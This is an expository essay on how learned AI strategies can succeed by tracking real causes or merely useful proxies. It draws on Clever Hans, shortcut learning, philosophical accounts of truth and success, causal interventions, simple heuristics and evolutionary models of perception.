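# Truth-tracking and merely useful correlations in learned AI strategies

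## Two ways a strategy can succeed

A system that learns from examples can give right answers by responding to what makes an answer right, or to something that merely tends to accompany it. As long as the two occur together, the system's record is the same either way. The difference matters in machine learning because engineers train a program on one set of examples and then use it in situations those examples did not cover. Psychologists encountered the problem earlier in animals, and the best-known case is a German horse called Clever Hans.

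### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to a Mr von Osten, who had trained him for years and seems to have believed in the results. By 1904 the horse was answering questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to read, add, name the days of the week and recognise musical notes. Observers proposed explanations ranging from acute hearing to thought-waves.

*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the decisive test. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that no one could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials with a questioner who knew the number and 8% of 49 with one who did not. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. He gave the right total in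 3 of 31 trials. When they repeated each sum knowing the total, he was right in 29 of 31.

Hans was therefore getting help, and Pfungst looked for its source. With large blinders on, Hans answered 6% of questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. He strained to see the person asking and, as far as Pfungst could tell, never looked at the things he was supposed to be counting. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they were waiting for, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, which was his signal to stop.

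Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six such trials had similar results. Researchers still use these two procedures, breaking the link between the cue and the right answer and setting the cue deliberately, to find out what a learned system relies on.

The horse's method worked well enough to earn him bread and carrots for years, because people seldom gave him a sum they could not do themselves.

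### The terms

A *strategy*, which machine-learning researchers usually call a policy, is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it predicts or does. A person can write the rule, or training can produce it. Hans's strategy was to tap while the questioner leaned forward and stop when the questioner's head came up.

The head movement was a *proxy*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. Arithmetic makes 7 the right answer to 3 plus 4, regardless of how anyone moves their head.

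*Causal structure* means the facts about which variables influence which, and hence what would change if one of them were different. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and brightness therefore vary together, although neither affects the other.

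An *intervention* changes one variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. For example, floodlights along a beach would brighten the night without affecting the tide. Pfungst also intervened when he stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, because he changed the cue while leaving the sum the same.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small mathematical example of why a learner might prefer the wrong variable. In it, X₁ is random noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus independent noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus independent noise of variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). When σ² is 10, the effect gets ten elevenths of the weight and the cause gets one eleventh. This is reasonable,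 because X₂ is then a closer measure of Y than X₁ is. But if someone sets X₂ to a million, Y does not change, and the prediction is off by about nine hundred thousand. If interventions on X₂ can be arbitrarily large, only the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone has bounded error.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those in which people use it. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The program can do well on these photographs by classifying the landscape, but that strategy fails when it is shown a cow on a beach.

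Last, a *world model* is information inside a system that can be used to predict the states of its environment and the effects of actions on them. Suppose one program forecasts tides from the brightness of the night sky, while another holds the positions of the moon and sun and the shape of the harbour. An engineer could also use the second program's information to work out how a new breakwater would change the water level. Only the second program has a world model, though both might forecast an ordinary month of tides well. Hans gave no sign of holding a total in mind. He tapped one too many times if the questioner's signal came slightly late and one too few if it came early. Pfungst concluded that the horse never knew in advance which tap would be the last.

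### What makes a rule a shortcut

Reliance on a proxy is often called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder testing conditions, such as those of the real world. In the paper's toy example, the researchers trained a simple neural network (a program whose many numerical settings are adjusted during training) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position.

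At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. Engineers usually test a program on examples held back at random from the same collection, but such a test can't distinguish between these rules. Someone has to vary the sizes to rule out pixel-counting and move the objects to rule out location. A test therefore exposes a shortcut only if someone has thought of that shortcut or happened to collect pictures in which it fails.

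The definition also depends on what someone intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People sort stars from moons by shape, so using location looks like cheating, but nothing in the training pictures favours either rule.

The related term *spurious correlation* is more confusing because people use it in different senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The link between tides and bright nights is spurious by that standard, though Bell and Wang point out that it is probably stable and could be useful for predicting tides. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past, and by that standard the same link is not spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on causal definitions.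 Researchers objected to correlations for separate reasons, which need not coincide: they were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, were not what a human would use, or did social harm.

Whether a strategy keeps working depends mostly on how its proxy came to be correlated with the answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds do tend to appear against water, so a program that relies on the background will work reasonably well wherever that remains true. But if the waterbird pictures happen to carry a signature, that correlation may disappear when someone else collects the pictures.

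### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick, a philosopher, wanted to say what separates knowing something from merely being right about it, and his answer supplies a more exact way to put the difference between the two kinds of success. Take a statement *p* that is true and that a person believes. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, which abridges his book of 1981, adds two conditions:

- if *p* were false, the person would not believe it;
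- if *p* were true, the person would believe it.

When both conditions hold, the belief *tracks the truth*. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at noon and concludes that it is noon fails the first condition, because he would have concluded the same at ten past. The second condition covers situations in which *p* stays true but other things change, so it matters even when *p* is true and the person believes it. Nozick borrows a case in which newspapers correctly report that a dictator is dead and then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. If he had heard them, he would have given up the belief like everyone else, so his belief does not track the truth.

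The test applies to outputs as well as beliefs, which makes Hans an awkward case. When he taps 7 for a questioner who knows that the sum is 7, both conditions hold, because if the sum had been 8, the questioner would have looked up one tap later and Hans would have tapped 8. His taps track the sum through the questioner's knowledge and head movements, but only if the questioner knows the answer. Whether Hans tracked the truth therefore depends on whether ignorant questioners count among the situations worth considering.

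Nozick's conditions for tracking cover only situations close to the actual one. For example, Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations, he does not know this, because had the object not been a barn, it might well have been an imitation, and he would have been fooled. If the imitations are all in another country, he may well know, even though nothing about Henry himself is different. Tracking depends on how a strategy relates to its surroundings, so moving the strategy somewhere else can stop it from tracking the truth without changing anything inside it.

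Philosophers have raised many objections to this as an account of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives one from Saul Kripke. Suppose the imitation barns are always green and the real ones always red, but Henry doesn't know that colour distinguishes them. Then his belief that he sees a *red barn* meets the first condition, but his belief that he sees a *barn* does not. This is an odd result if neither belief is knowledge. Most epistemologists now reject the first condition as a requirement on knowledge, mainly because it implies that someone can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless person deceived by a demon. A popular replacement, *safety*, requires that *p* is true in all nearby situations where the person believes *p*.

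These objections matter less if one only wants to describe how a system's outputs depend on the facts, without deciding whether the result is knowledge. Kripke's barns are even useful for this, since they show how a coincidence in the surroundings can make a belief track the truth. The vagueness of "nearby" is harder to avoid. It also affects the safety condition and any attempt to say whether a trained program tracks anything. For a program, though, one can sometimes replace closeness with a probability.

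### When the proxy is the better bet

Suppose a system has to predict a label that is equally often 0 or 1. It observes a causal feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time and a proxy that agrees 90% of the time. For either label, the chance that one feature agrees with it is the same whether or not the other does. The numbers follow a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from pictures of handwritten digits. In that test, the digit's shape is more weakly linked to the label than an added colour is, until the colour's link reverses. In 1,000 cases, one would expect the following.

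| Which feature agrees with the label | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 675 | 75 |
| Proxy only | 225 | 25 |
| Causal feature only | 75 | 675 |
| Neither | 25 | 225 |

In the "before" column, the best possible rule always follows the proxy. When the two features agree, either one gives the same answer. When they conflict, the proxy is right 225 times and the causal feature 75 times. Log-odds lead to the same rule. The proxy's odds of 9 to 1 have a natural logarithm of 2.20, and the causal feature's odds of 3 to 1 have one of 1.10, so the proxy outweighs the causal feature in every conflict. The rule scores 90%, and a learner could reach that score without using the causal feature at all.

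If the proxy's agreement then falls to 10%, the accuracy of the rule that follows it also falls to 10%, far below guessing. A rule that follows the causal feature stays at 75%.

The causal rule does better only if the change happens. If that has probability *p*, the proxy's expected score is 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*, or 0.9 − 0.8*p*, while the causal rule scores 0.75 either way. The proxy therefore has the higher expected score when *p* is below 0.1875. Someone who thinks the chance of a change is one in ten can rationally rely on the proxy, because its expected score is 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the causal rule.

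The calculation weights all errors equally and uses only the average. That is reasonable if the change affects scattered cases one at a time. If it affects every case at once, the choice is between a certain 75% and a gamble on 90% or 10%, and a hospital or an airline might reject the gamble even when *p* is well under 0.19.

A system that can tell whether the change has occurred can do better than either strategy. It can follow the proxy before the change and answer the opposite afterwards, scoring 90% throughout. To do that, it needs to know something about what connects the proxy to the label, which is a piece of causal structure. Some theorems generalize this point, linking good performance across many changes to a causal model.

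An ordinary learner is not in that position. Training favours proxies for other reasons too, but the arithmetic alone is enough to favour them here. If all the examples come from before the change, they contain no information about *p*, and the rule that fits them best is the one that would be right if *p* were zero.

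## Philosophical arguments from success to truth

Scores on past examples show whether a learner's answers were right, but not why. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much anyone can infer from such success. Some treat success as evidence that a belief is true, while the pragmatists, who were most active in America around 1900, thought that truth consisted in success.

### Truth as what works

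William James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, asked what practical difference it makes to someone that a belief is true. He imagined being lost and starving in the woods and finding what looks like a cow-path. If he thinks there is a house at the end, he follows the path and saves himself. James reasoned that if the truth of a belief made no difference to anyone's experience, the word "truth" would mean nothing. He answered that true beliefs, unlike false ones, lead people to what they expect and need. He concluded that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking".

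James required a true belief to be expedient in the long run and on the whole, a condition his critics tended to drop. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, was expedient for centuries. James was willing to call it true within the limits of what people had then experienced, but false absolutely speaking. By the same standard, a shortcut that works on every training image but fails on the next collection of images is not true either.

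Bertrand Russell replied in 1908, in an article reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*. He granted that false beliefs seem to be clearly useful in few cases, if any, but he denied that "true" means "useful". He compared usefulness to a library catalogue, which people check to find out whether the library has a book. Even if the catalogue has no mistakes, someone who says that a book is in the library means that it is on a shelf, not that it is listed. Usefulness could therefore be at most a sign of truth, and Russell thought it a poor one, because it is easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing so has done more good than harm.

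He also pointed out that "working" has two senses. Scientists say a hypothesis works when what they deduce from it turns out to be true, while pragmatists counted all the good effects of believing it, including comfort. An engineer can likewise train a program to match recorded outcomes or to earn users' approval, and a flattering answer may earn approval without matching any recorded outcome.

James, in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), answered that Russell had confused what a belief is about with what makes it true. A woman who believes that other people exist has a belief about those people, and she may never have considered whether it is useful. James added that her belief is true only if other people exist. This answers the charge that a pragmatist could call a belief true even if its object did not exist, but it concedes much of Russell's point. If other people must exist for the belief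 to be true, then their existence explains why the belief was useful. James resisted that conclusion by saying that "true" always means true for a particular believer, which is the part of his theory that Russell's objection damages most.

### Success whatever the agent wants

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, made a more limited proposal in 1927, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that one might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) describes how J. T. Whyte later turned this into a theory of beliefs in general. According to Whyte, a belief's truth condition is the condition that would guarantee that the actions it leads to fulfil the agent's desires, whatever those are.

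The last clause is there because a false belief can serve a single goal well. A nervous man may do better at a job interview if he believes he is the strongest candidate, even if he isn't. But if he also wants to bet on which candidate will score highest in a written test, or recommend the best one to a friend, the same belief would lead him to choose himself, and he would succeed reliably only if he really were the best.

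The clause also helps settle what a belief is about. A chicken that only wants a meal could do equally well by treating the caterpillars as poisonous or as not worth eating. If it also wanted to poison a fox, it would succeed only if the caterpillars were poisonous, not if they merely tasted foul. Each new purpose rules out conditions that served the earlier ones. An engineer who trains a network on a single task tests it against a single purpose, so the network's success leaves open many conditions that a wider range of purposes would distinguish.

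According to success semantics, the chicken's belief is about poison, even though the chicken uses stripes as a proxy for it. If a harmless caterpillar has the same stripes, the chicken's belief that it is poisonous is false, so a failure of the proxy counts as an error about the world.

The first of two main difficulties critics raised was that no single true belief guarantees success, because an agent's other beliefs can misdirect the action. Someone may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders reply that the same belief contributes to many actions in combination with different beliefs, and that one can work out its content from all those actions together, as one solves simultaneous equations.

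The second is harder to answer. Even if all of a person's beliefs about the cookies are true, the cupboard may be locked. Whyte proposed that people also act on a belief that nothing stands in their way. Nanay thinks this fails on either reading. If it means the belief people need before they will act, it is too weak, because people often try things they think have only a chance of succeeding. If it means whatever further belief would guarantee success, success follows by definition and the theory explains nothing. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* replies that the principle does not require agents to represent every possible obstacle explicitly. Nanay instead restricts the theory to the simple mental states that directly guide movement. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the revised versions leave the problems unsolved.

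Most of these problems come from the word "guarantee", which the comparison with proxies doesn't need. A true belief about where the cookies are raises the chance of success for someone who wants to eat them, hide them or count them. A false belief might help with one of these by luck, but is unlikely to help with all three.

Some philosophers doubt that the truth of a belief explains the success of acting on it. Gamester (2017) sets out their reply in *Truth*. A man finds the cookies because he believed they were in the cupboard and they were in the cupboard. That explanation doesn't use the word "true", which is needed only to generalise over many such cases. The reply doesn't undermine the comparison with proxies, since the explanation still depends on where the cookies were.

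Scientists who study brains and neural networks have run into similar questions about internal states. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things that researchers may have in mind when they say that a state represents something:

- it carries information about that thing;
- the information is useful for the system's goals;
- the information is in a format that the rest of the system can process;
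- the rest of the system actually uses it.

A state can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before it can easily use that information. Usefulness also depends on the task. A rat searching a maze for food can ignore the texture of the walls, but the texture matters if the rat is looking for a place to climb out.

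Baker and colleagues also show why information is not enough to define error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right. Their visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, because the glasses only reverse the mapping. To say that it misrepresents the position, we have to consider what the person does with the information and whether the action succeeds, as Ramsey did with the chicken.

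### The success of science

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *Mathematics, Matter and Method*, argued from the success of science to the approximate truth of its mature theories. These theories make very accurate predictions, some of them about things their inventors had never considered. Such success is expected if the theories are at least approximately true, and would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. Putnam concluded that realism, the view that such theories are approximately true, is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle.

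A prediction from 1818 shows why many people find the argument from success to truth persuasive. Augustin Fresnel had submitted a wave theory of light to a competition, and Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen offered an explanation of scientific success without appealing to truth. Scientists propose many theories and drop the ones that fail, so the ones still in use are successful. He compared this with a mouse that runs from cats. We need not suppose that the mouse understands the cat is its enemy, because mice that did not run have left few descendants.

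In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton replied with the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does. Similarly, weeding out failed theories explains why the surviving theories have a good record, but not what made Fresnel's theory succeed. It also doesn't explain why a theory that scientists chose for its past successes should keep succeeding in new tests.

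Training a neural network is also a selection process, since the training program repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce error. Van Fraassen's explanation therefore covers a network's success on its training examples, whatever the network has learned. Continued success on unfamiliar examples needs a further explanation, which could still be that the network relies on a proxy that happens to have stayed correlated with the right answer.

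The strength of the inference from success to truth depends partly on how many of the candidate theories are false, as Colin Howson argued in *Hume's Problem* (2000). Suppose there are 100,000 candidates, of which 100 are approximately true, and that all the true ones pass the tests along with 1% of the false ones. Then 100 true theories and 999 false ones pass, so a theory that passes has only a 9% chance of being true. If the tests are hard enough that only one false theory in 10,000 passes, about 10 false theories pass and the chance rises to 91%. The inference therefore also depends on how well the tests separate true theories from false ones. Testing a network on more photographs from the same collection, for instance, does not reveal that it relies on background scenery.

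The best-known objection to Putnam is historical. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) lists theories that were successful in their day and are now considered false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat as a fluid, and the ether through which light waves were supposed to travel. Fresnel's theory was an ether theory, so the bright spot supports Laudan's objection as well as Putnam's argument.

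Realists usually reply by dividing each theory into parts. Pierre-Simon Laplace believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, when he corrected Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which had come out about 15% too low. His correction relied on the fact that air warms when a sound wave compresses it and has no time to lose the heat. The calculation works whether or not heat is a fluid. In *Scientific Realism*, Stathis Psillos (1999) argued that the parts responsible for a theory's success have generally survived. Russell had already made a similar point in *Philosophical Essays*, writing that people expect scientific hypotheses to contain some falsehood and to work because of the part that is true.

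This reply is good, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, P. Kyle Stanford (2006) objected that scientists often considered the parts that were later discarded indispensable, and that picking out the true parts of an old theory by comparing it with the current one is no great achievement. This is a real difficulty for anyone deciding today whether to trust a theory or a program. With a program, though, one can sometimes disable a part and check whether the rest still gives the right answers, which nobody could do with Laplace's theory.

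### Approximations and proxies

A false theory can be worth keeping if its errors are small and predictable. Newton's formula for a body's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* is its speed. According to relativity, the kinetic energy is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The table gives both in units of *mc*².

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Newton | Relativity | Newton's value is too low by |
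|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000500 | 0.0000500 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

At low speeds the shortfall is about three quarters of *v*²/*c*², so doubling the speed makes it four times as large. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can use Newton's formula up to about 11% of the speed of light. Someone in 1850 could not have calculated this limit, because doing so requires relativity. But even without relativity, a physicist who tested the formula at higher and higher speeds would have seen small errors before large ones.

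A program that relies on a proxy can fail without warning. If it recognises cows by their pasture, it can identify them correctly in every field and then fail on the first cow on a beach, with no gradual decline in accuracy beforehand.

A theory can predict one quantity well and another badly. Ptolemy's model of the Moon gave fairly good positions in the sky, but it put the Moon nearly twice as far away at some times as at others. The Moon's disc would then sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, which anyone could see was false. The model was still good enough for an astrologer who only wanted to know which constellation the Moon was in, but its success at that task was no evidence about the Moon's distance.

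### Causes and interventions

James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) makes the difference between a cause and a proxy more precise. Roughly, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable in question, and must not be correlated with any other cause of the outcome. If people pushed the needle only when they saw dark clouds, storms would often follow even though the needle doesn't cause them.

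A causal relation may hold only within limits. A spring, for example, pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only up to the point where it deforms. Woodward calls a relation *invariant* if it holds under some range of interventions, which can be wide or narrow. Newton's formula is invariant at ordinary speeds, since throwing a ball harder gives it very nearly the energy the formula predicts. The relation between the barometer and the storm stops holding as soon as someone moves the needle.

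The difference between tracking causes and tracking useful correlations affects ordinary predictions. *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which rain causes accidents both by making roads slippery and by making it harder to see. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the roads are in normal condition on 10% of rainy days and 90% of dry ones. On normal roads, the chance of an accident is 3% in the rain and 1% in dry weather. Accidents then happen on about 1.1% of the days when the roads happen to be normal, because nearly all those days are dry. A forecaster needs that figure, but a council deciding whether to treat the roads so that they are normal every day needs to know that accidents would happen on 1.6% of days, because it would still rain as often as before.

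Kungurtsev and colleagues use the example to criticise machine-learning methods meant to discover causes from data. Such methods typically assume that the data include every common cause of the variables, which is rarely true outside closed systems. The methods also imply that certain variables should be statistically independent, given certain others. Kungurtsev and colleagues could not find a paper on real data in which all the tests for this independence came out as required. They also argue that "cause" means somewhat different things in different sciences. A physicist's equations may describe everything that matters in a system, but biologists study open systems with processes at many scales, and social scientists can't model a person completely. In those fields, they say, a firm causal claim needs consistent evidence of several kinds.

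A related problem is which variables to use. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, discuss total cholesterol, which combines a kind thought to promote heart disease with a kind thought to protect against it. The effect of a one-tenth rise in a patient's total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind rises.

These are good reasons to distrust the phrase "the underlying causal structure" when nobody says which variables and interventions it covers, but a cause is still different from a proxy. A person can be unsure what causes heart disease, and how best to describe it, and still be confident that changing the numbers on a cholesterol report won't cure anyone.

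Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, raises a different doubt, about whether the standard accounts of causal inference fit what language models do. He begins with an argument much like Putnam's, that the models predict text so well that they seem to need a "world model" with causal structure. Yet they don't carry out the calculations that the leading formal theories prescribe. Pietsch thinks they use an older logic instead, in which cases are compared to find which circumstances make a difference to the outcome. On this account, they need vast amounts of text because the same words have to appear in many different contexts.

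The logic is sound if the right comparisons are available. A learner needs some pasture photographs without cows and some beach photographs with cows to find out that pasture makes no difference to whether an animal is a cow. Text records what people wrote, and Pietsch says that its causal structure corresponds to the world's only if the collection of texts is well chosen. His premise about success has the weakness that van Fraassen found in Putnam's, because training would have selected for good prediction whatever the predictions were based on.

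### When leaving things out helps

Most of these arguments assume that a fuller and more accurate model should do better. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that it often does worse, and that people do well to rely on simple rules, which he calls fast and frugal heuristics.

The main evidence concerns a rule called *take-the-best*. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger from clues such as whether each has a university or a top football team. They check the clues in order of past reliability, choose by the first one on which the cities differ, and ignore the rest. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared this rule with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every clue and adds up the weighted clues, and with tallying, which counts the clues favouring each city and weights them equally.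 They used 20 real data sets, on subjects from school drop-out rates to the fertility of fish, and fitted each method on half of the data before testing it on the other half.

| Method | Clues used, on average | Accuracy on the data used for fitting | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

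Regression fitted the first half best and predicted the second half worst. The *bias-variance trade-off* explains why. A prediction's average squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and noise that no method can predict. Bias is how far off the method is on average over many possible samples, and variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample to the next. A method that ignores a clue is biased if the clue matters, but it avoids the error of estimating that clue's weight.

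Suppose a clue and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the clue is unrelated to the other clues and has a true weight of 0.1. Leaving the clue out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the average squared error. Estimating its weight from 50 examples adds about 1/50, or 0.02, so it is better to ignore the clue even though it is informative. With 200 examples, estimating the weight adds only about 0.005, so it is better to include the clue.

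The result therefore depends on the amount of data and the competing method. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, constructed a range of methods with ordinary regression at one end and the heuristics at the other. Methods in the middle, which gave less weight to uncertain clues without discarding them, did best in all their simulations. Limiting the influence of weak evidence seems to help, and take-the-best does this crudely but with little computation.

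None of this shows that proxies are better than causes. Take-the-best limits how many clues a person uses, but not what kind. A rule that uses one causal clue is as simple as a rule that uses one proxy. The 20 data sets also did not test what happens when conditions change, because both halves of each set came from the same source. If the relation between the top clue and the answer reversed, take-the-best would be wrong in every case decided by that clue, regardless of the other clues. Gigerenzer accepts that a heuristic works only where it suits its environment, so his argument gives no reason to expect a heuristic to keep working after a change that makes its best clue unreliable.

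One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples holds up much better. He says that fielders use the *gaze heuristic* to catch a high ball. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder looks at it and runs so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. The fielder could in principle instead estimate the ball's speed, angle and spin, allow for the wind, and calculate where it will land.

This works because, when the ball is at height *h* above his eyes and his gaze makes an angle *α* with the ground, the horizontal distance between him and the ball is *h*/tan *α*. At 45 degrees, a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away horizontally, and when it has fallen to 5 metres, it is 5 metres away. As long as he keeps the angle constant, the distance shrinks in proportion to the height, and they reach zero together. A gust of wind changes how he has to run, but not this relation. The rule fails if he loses sight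 of the ball or can't run fast enough.

The fielder's rule is thus reliable in conditions he has never met, even if he knows nothing about wind or spin. It depends on a causal relation, since his running controls the angle of his gaze, but he doesn't have to represent that relation to benefit from it. He can't use the gaze heuristic for other purposes, such as standing still and saying where to put a bucket to catch the ball.

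## Evolutionary models of accurate and useful perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that human perception in general guides people's actions without showing them what the world is like, much as a fielder can catch a ball without knowing where it will land. Most vision scientists assume that natural selection has made perception broadly accurate, because animals that see more accurately should leave more offspring. Hoffman and his colleagues have tested that assumption with mathematical models of evolution.

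The debate is about whether perception is *veridical*, meaning that it preserves distinctions and relations that exist in the world. For example, a frog's sense of salt is veridical if saltier water never tastes less salty to it. Hoffman's *interface theory of perception* compares what people see to the icons on a computer desktop. Someone can open a file by clicking a blue icon in the corner of the screen, although the file itself is neither blue nor in a corner.

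### The territory games

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) describes contests between simulated animals that perceive in different ways. In each contest, two animals choose among three territories, each containing 1 to 100 units of a resource such as water. One animal picks a territory, and the other then picks from the remaining two. Each gets the payoff of its territory, minus a deduction for the energy it spends on perceiving. Pairs form at random in an infinite population, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common from one generation to the next.

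In the simplest game, more of the resource is always better. One kind of animal sees the exact quantity in each territory. The other sees green if the quantity is above some threshold and red otherwise. The red-green animal uses 1 bit of information per territory, compared with about 6.6 bits for the exact perceiver, and it chooses first because seeing less takes less time. It drives the exact perceiver to extinction with most thresholds. The exact perceiver wins only if the threshold is poor and gathering information takes little energy. The red-green animal's perception is still accurate, though less detailed, because every green territory contains more than every red one.

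A second game is more relevant to Hoffman's theory. The payoff now follows a bell curve that peaks at 50 units, as it might for an animal that can die of thirst or drown. Three kinds of perceiver compete:

- the *exact* perceiver sees the quantity and knows what each of the 100 quantities is worth;
- the *ordered* perceiver sees three colours, each covering one unbroken range of quantities;
- the *interface* perceiver also sees three colours, but they follow the payoff, so that one colour covers quantities near 50, another covers both moderately low and moderately high ones, and the third covers both extremes.

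The table gives each one's average payoff against an interface perceiver. Mark and colleagues expressed the cost of information as a percentage of the exact perceiver's payoff, and applied the same cost per bit to the other two.

| Perceiver | Information is free | Cost is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 61.38 |
| Ordered | 59.05 | 58.66 |

When information is free, the exact perceiver takes over the population. The interface perceiver takes over once information costs more than about 4.3%. That threshold falls to 2.8% with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory. Mark and colleagues concluded only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction.

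Storing payoffs accounts for about three quarters of the exact perceiver's total cost. The model's cost formula counts about 20 bits for seeing three territories and 664 bits for storing the payoffs of 100 quantities, though each stored bit costs a tenth as much. An animal that saw exact quantities but remembered only that 50 is best would have a much lower cost.

The comparison between the two three-colour perceivers is fairer because the same amount is deducted from both scores for information. The interface perceiver leads by about 2.7 points, whatever the size of that deduction. An animal that can have only a few categories and has only one payoff curve does better to group quantities by payoff than by size.

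### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

A later theorem, from Prakash, Stephens and colleagues' *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, is stronger and doesn't rely on a penalty for gathering information. In the paper's model, the world can be in many states, some more probable than others. A perceptual map turns each world state into one of a smaller number of sensory states, and a fitness function gives each world state a payoff. Two kinds of organism compete for territories. They have the same perceptual map, and both know the map, the probabilities and the payoffs.

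The *truth* strategy works out which world state most probably caused each sensory state on offer, then picks the sensory state whose world state has the highest payoff. The *fitness-only* strategy averages the payoffs of all the world states that could have caused each sensory state, weighted by their probability, and picks the sensory state with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensory signals. The probabilities in the table follow from Bayes' rule, given how common each food is and how often it produces each signal.

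| Food | Payoff | Probability after signal 1 | Probability after signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 3/15 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 3/15 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 9/15 |

Signal 1 probably means food B, worth 4, and signal 2 probably means food C, worth 3. The truth strategy therefore chooses signal 1, whose average payoff is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. The fitness-only strategy also counts the one-in-five chance that signal 2 means food A, worth 20, so it chooses signal 2, whose average payoff is (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6.

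The proof has three steps. First, the fitness-only strategy by definition chooses the option with the highest average payoff, so the truth strategy can't choose one with a higher average payoff.

The proof then allows for competition. Two organisms may want the same territory, so that one has to take its second choice. If the two strategies have different favourites, fitness-only does at least as well as truth against either kind of opponent, and better except when they tie, so it displaces truth. If they have the same favourite, the outcome can depend on their second choices.

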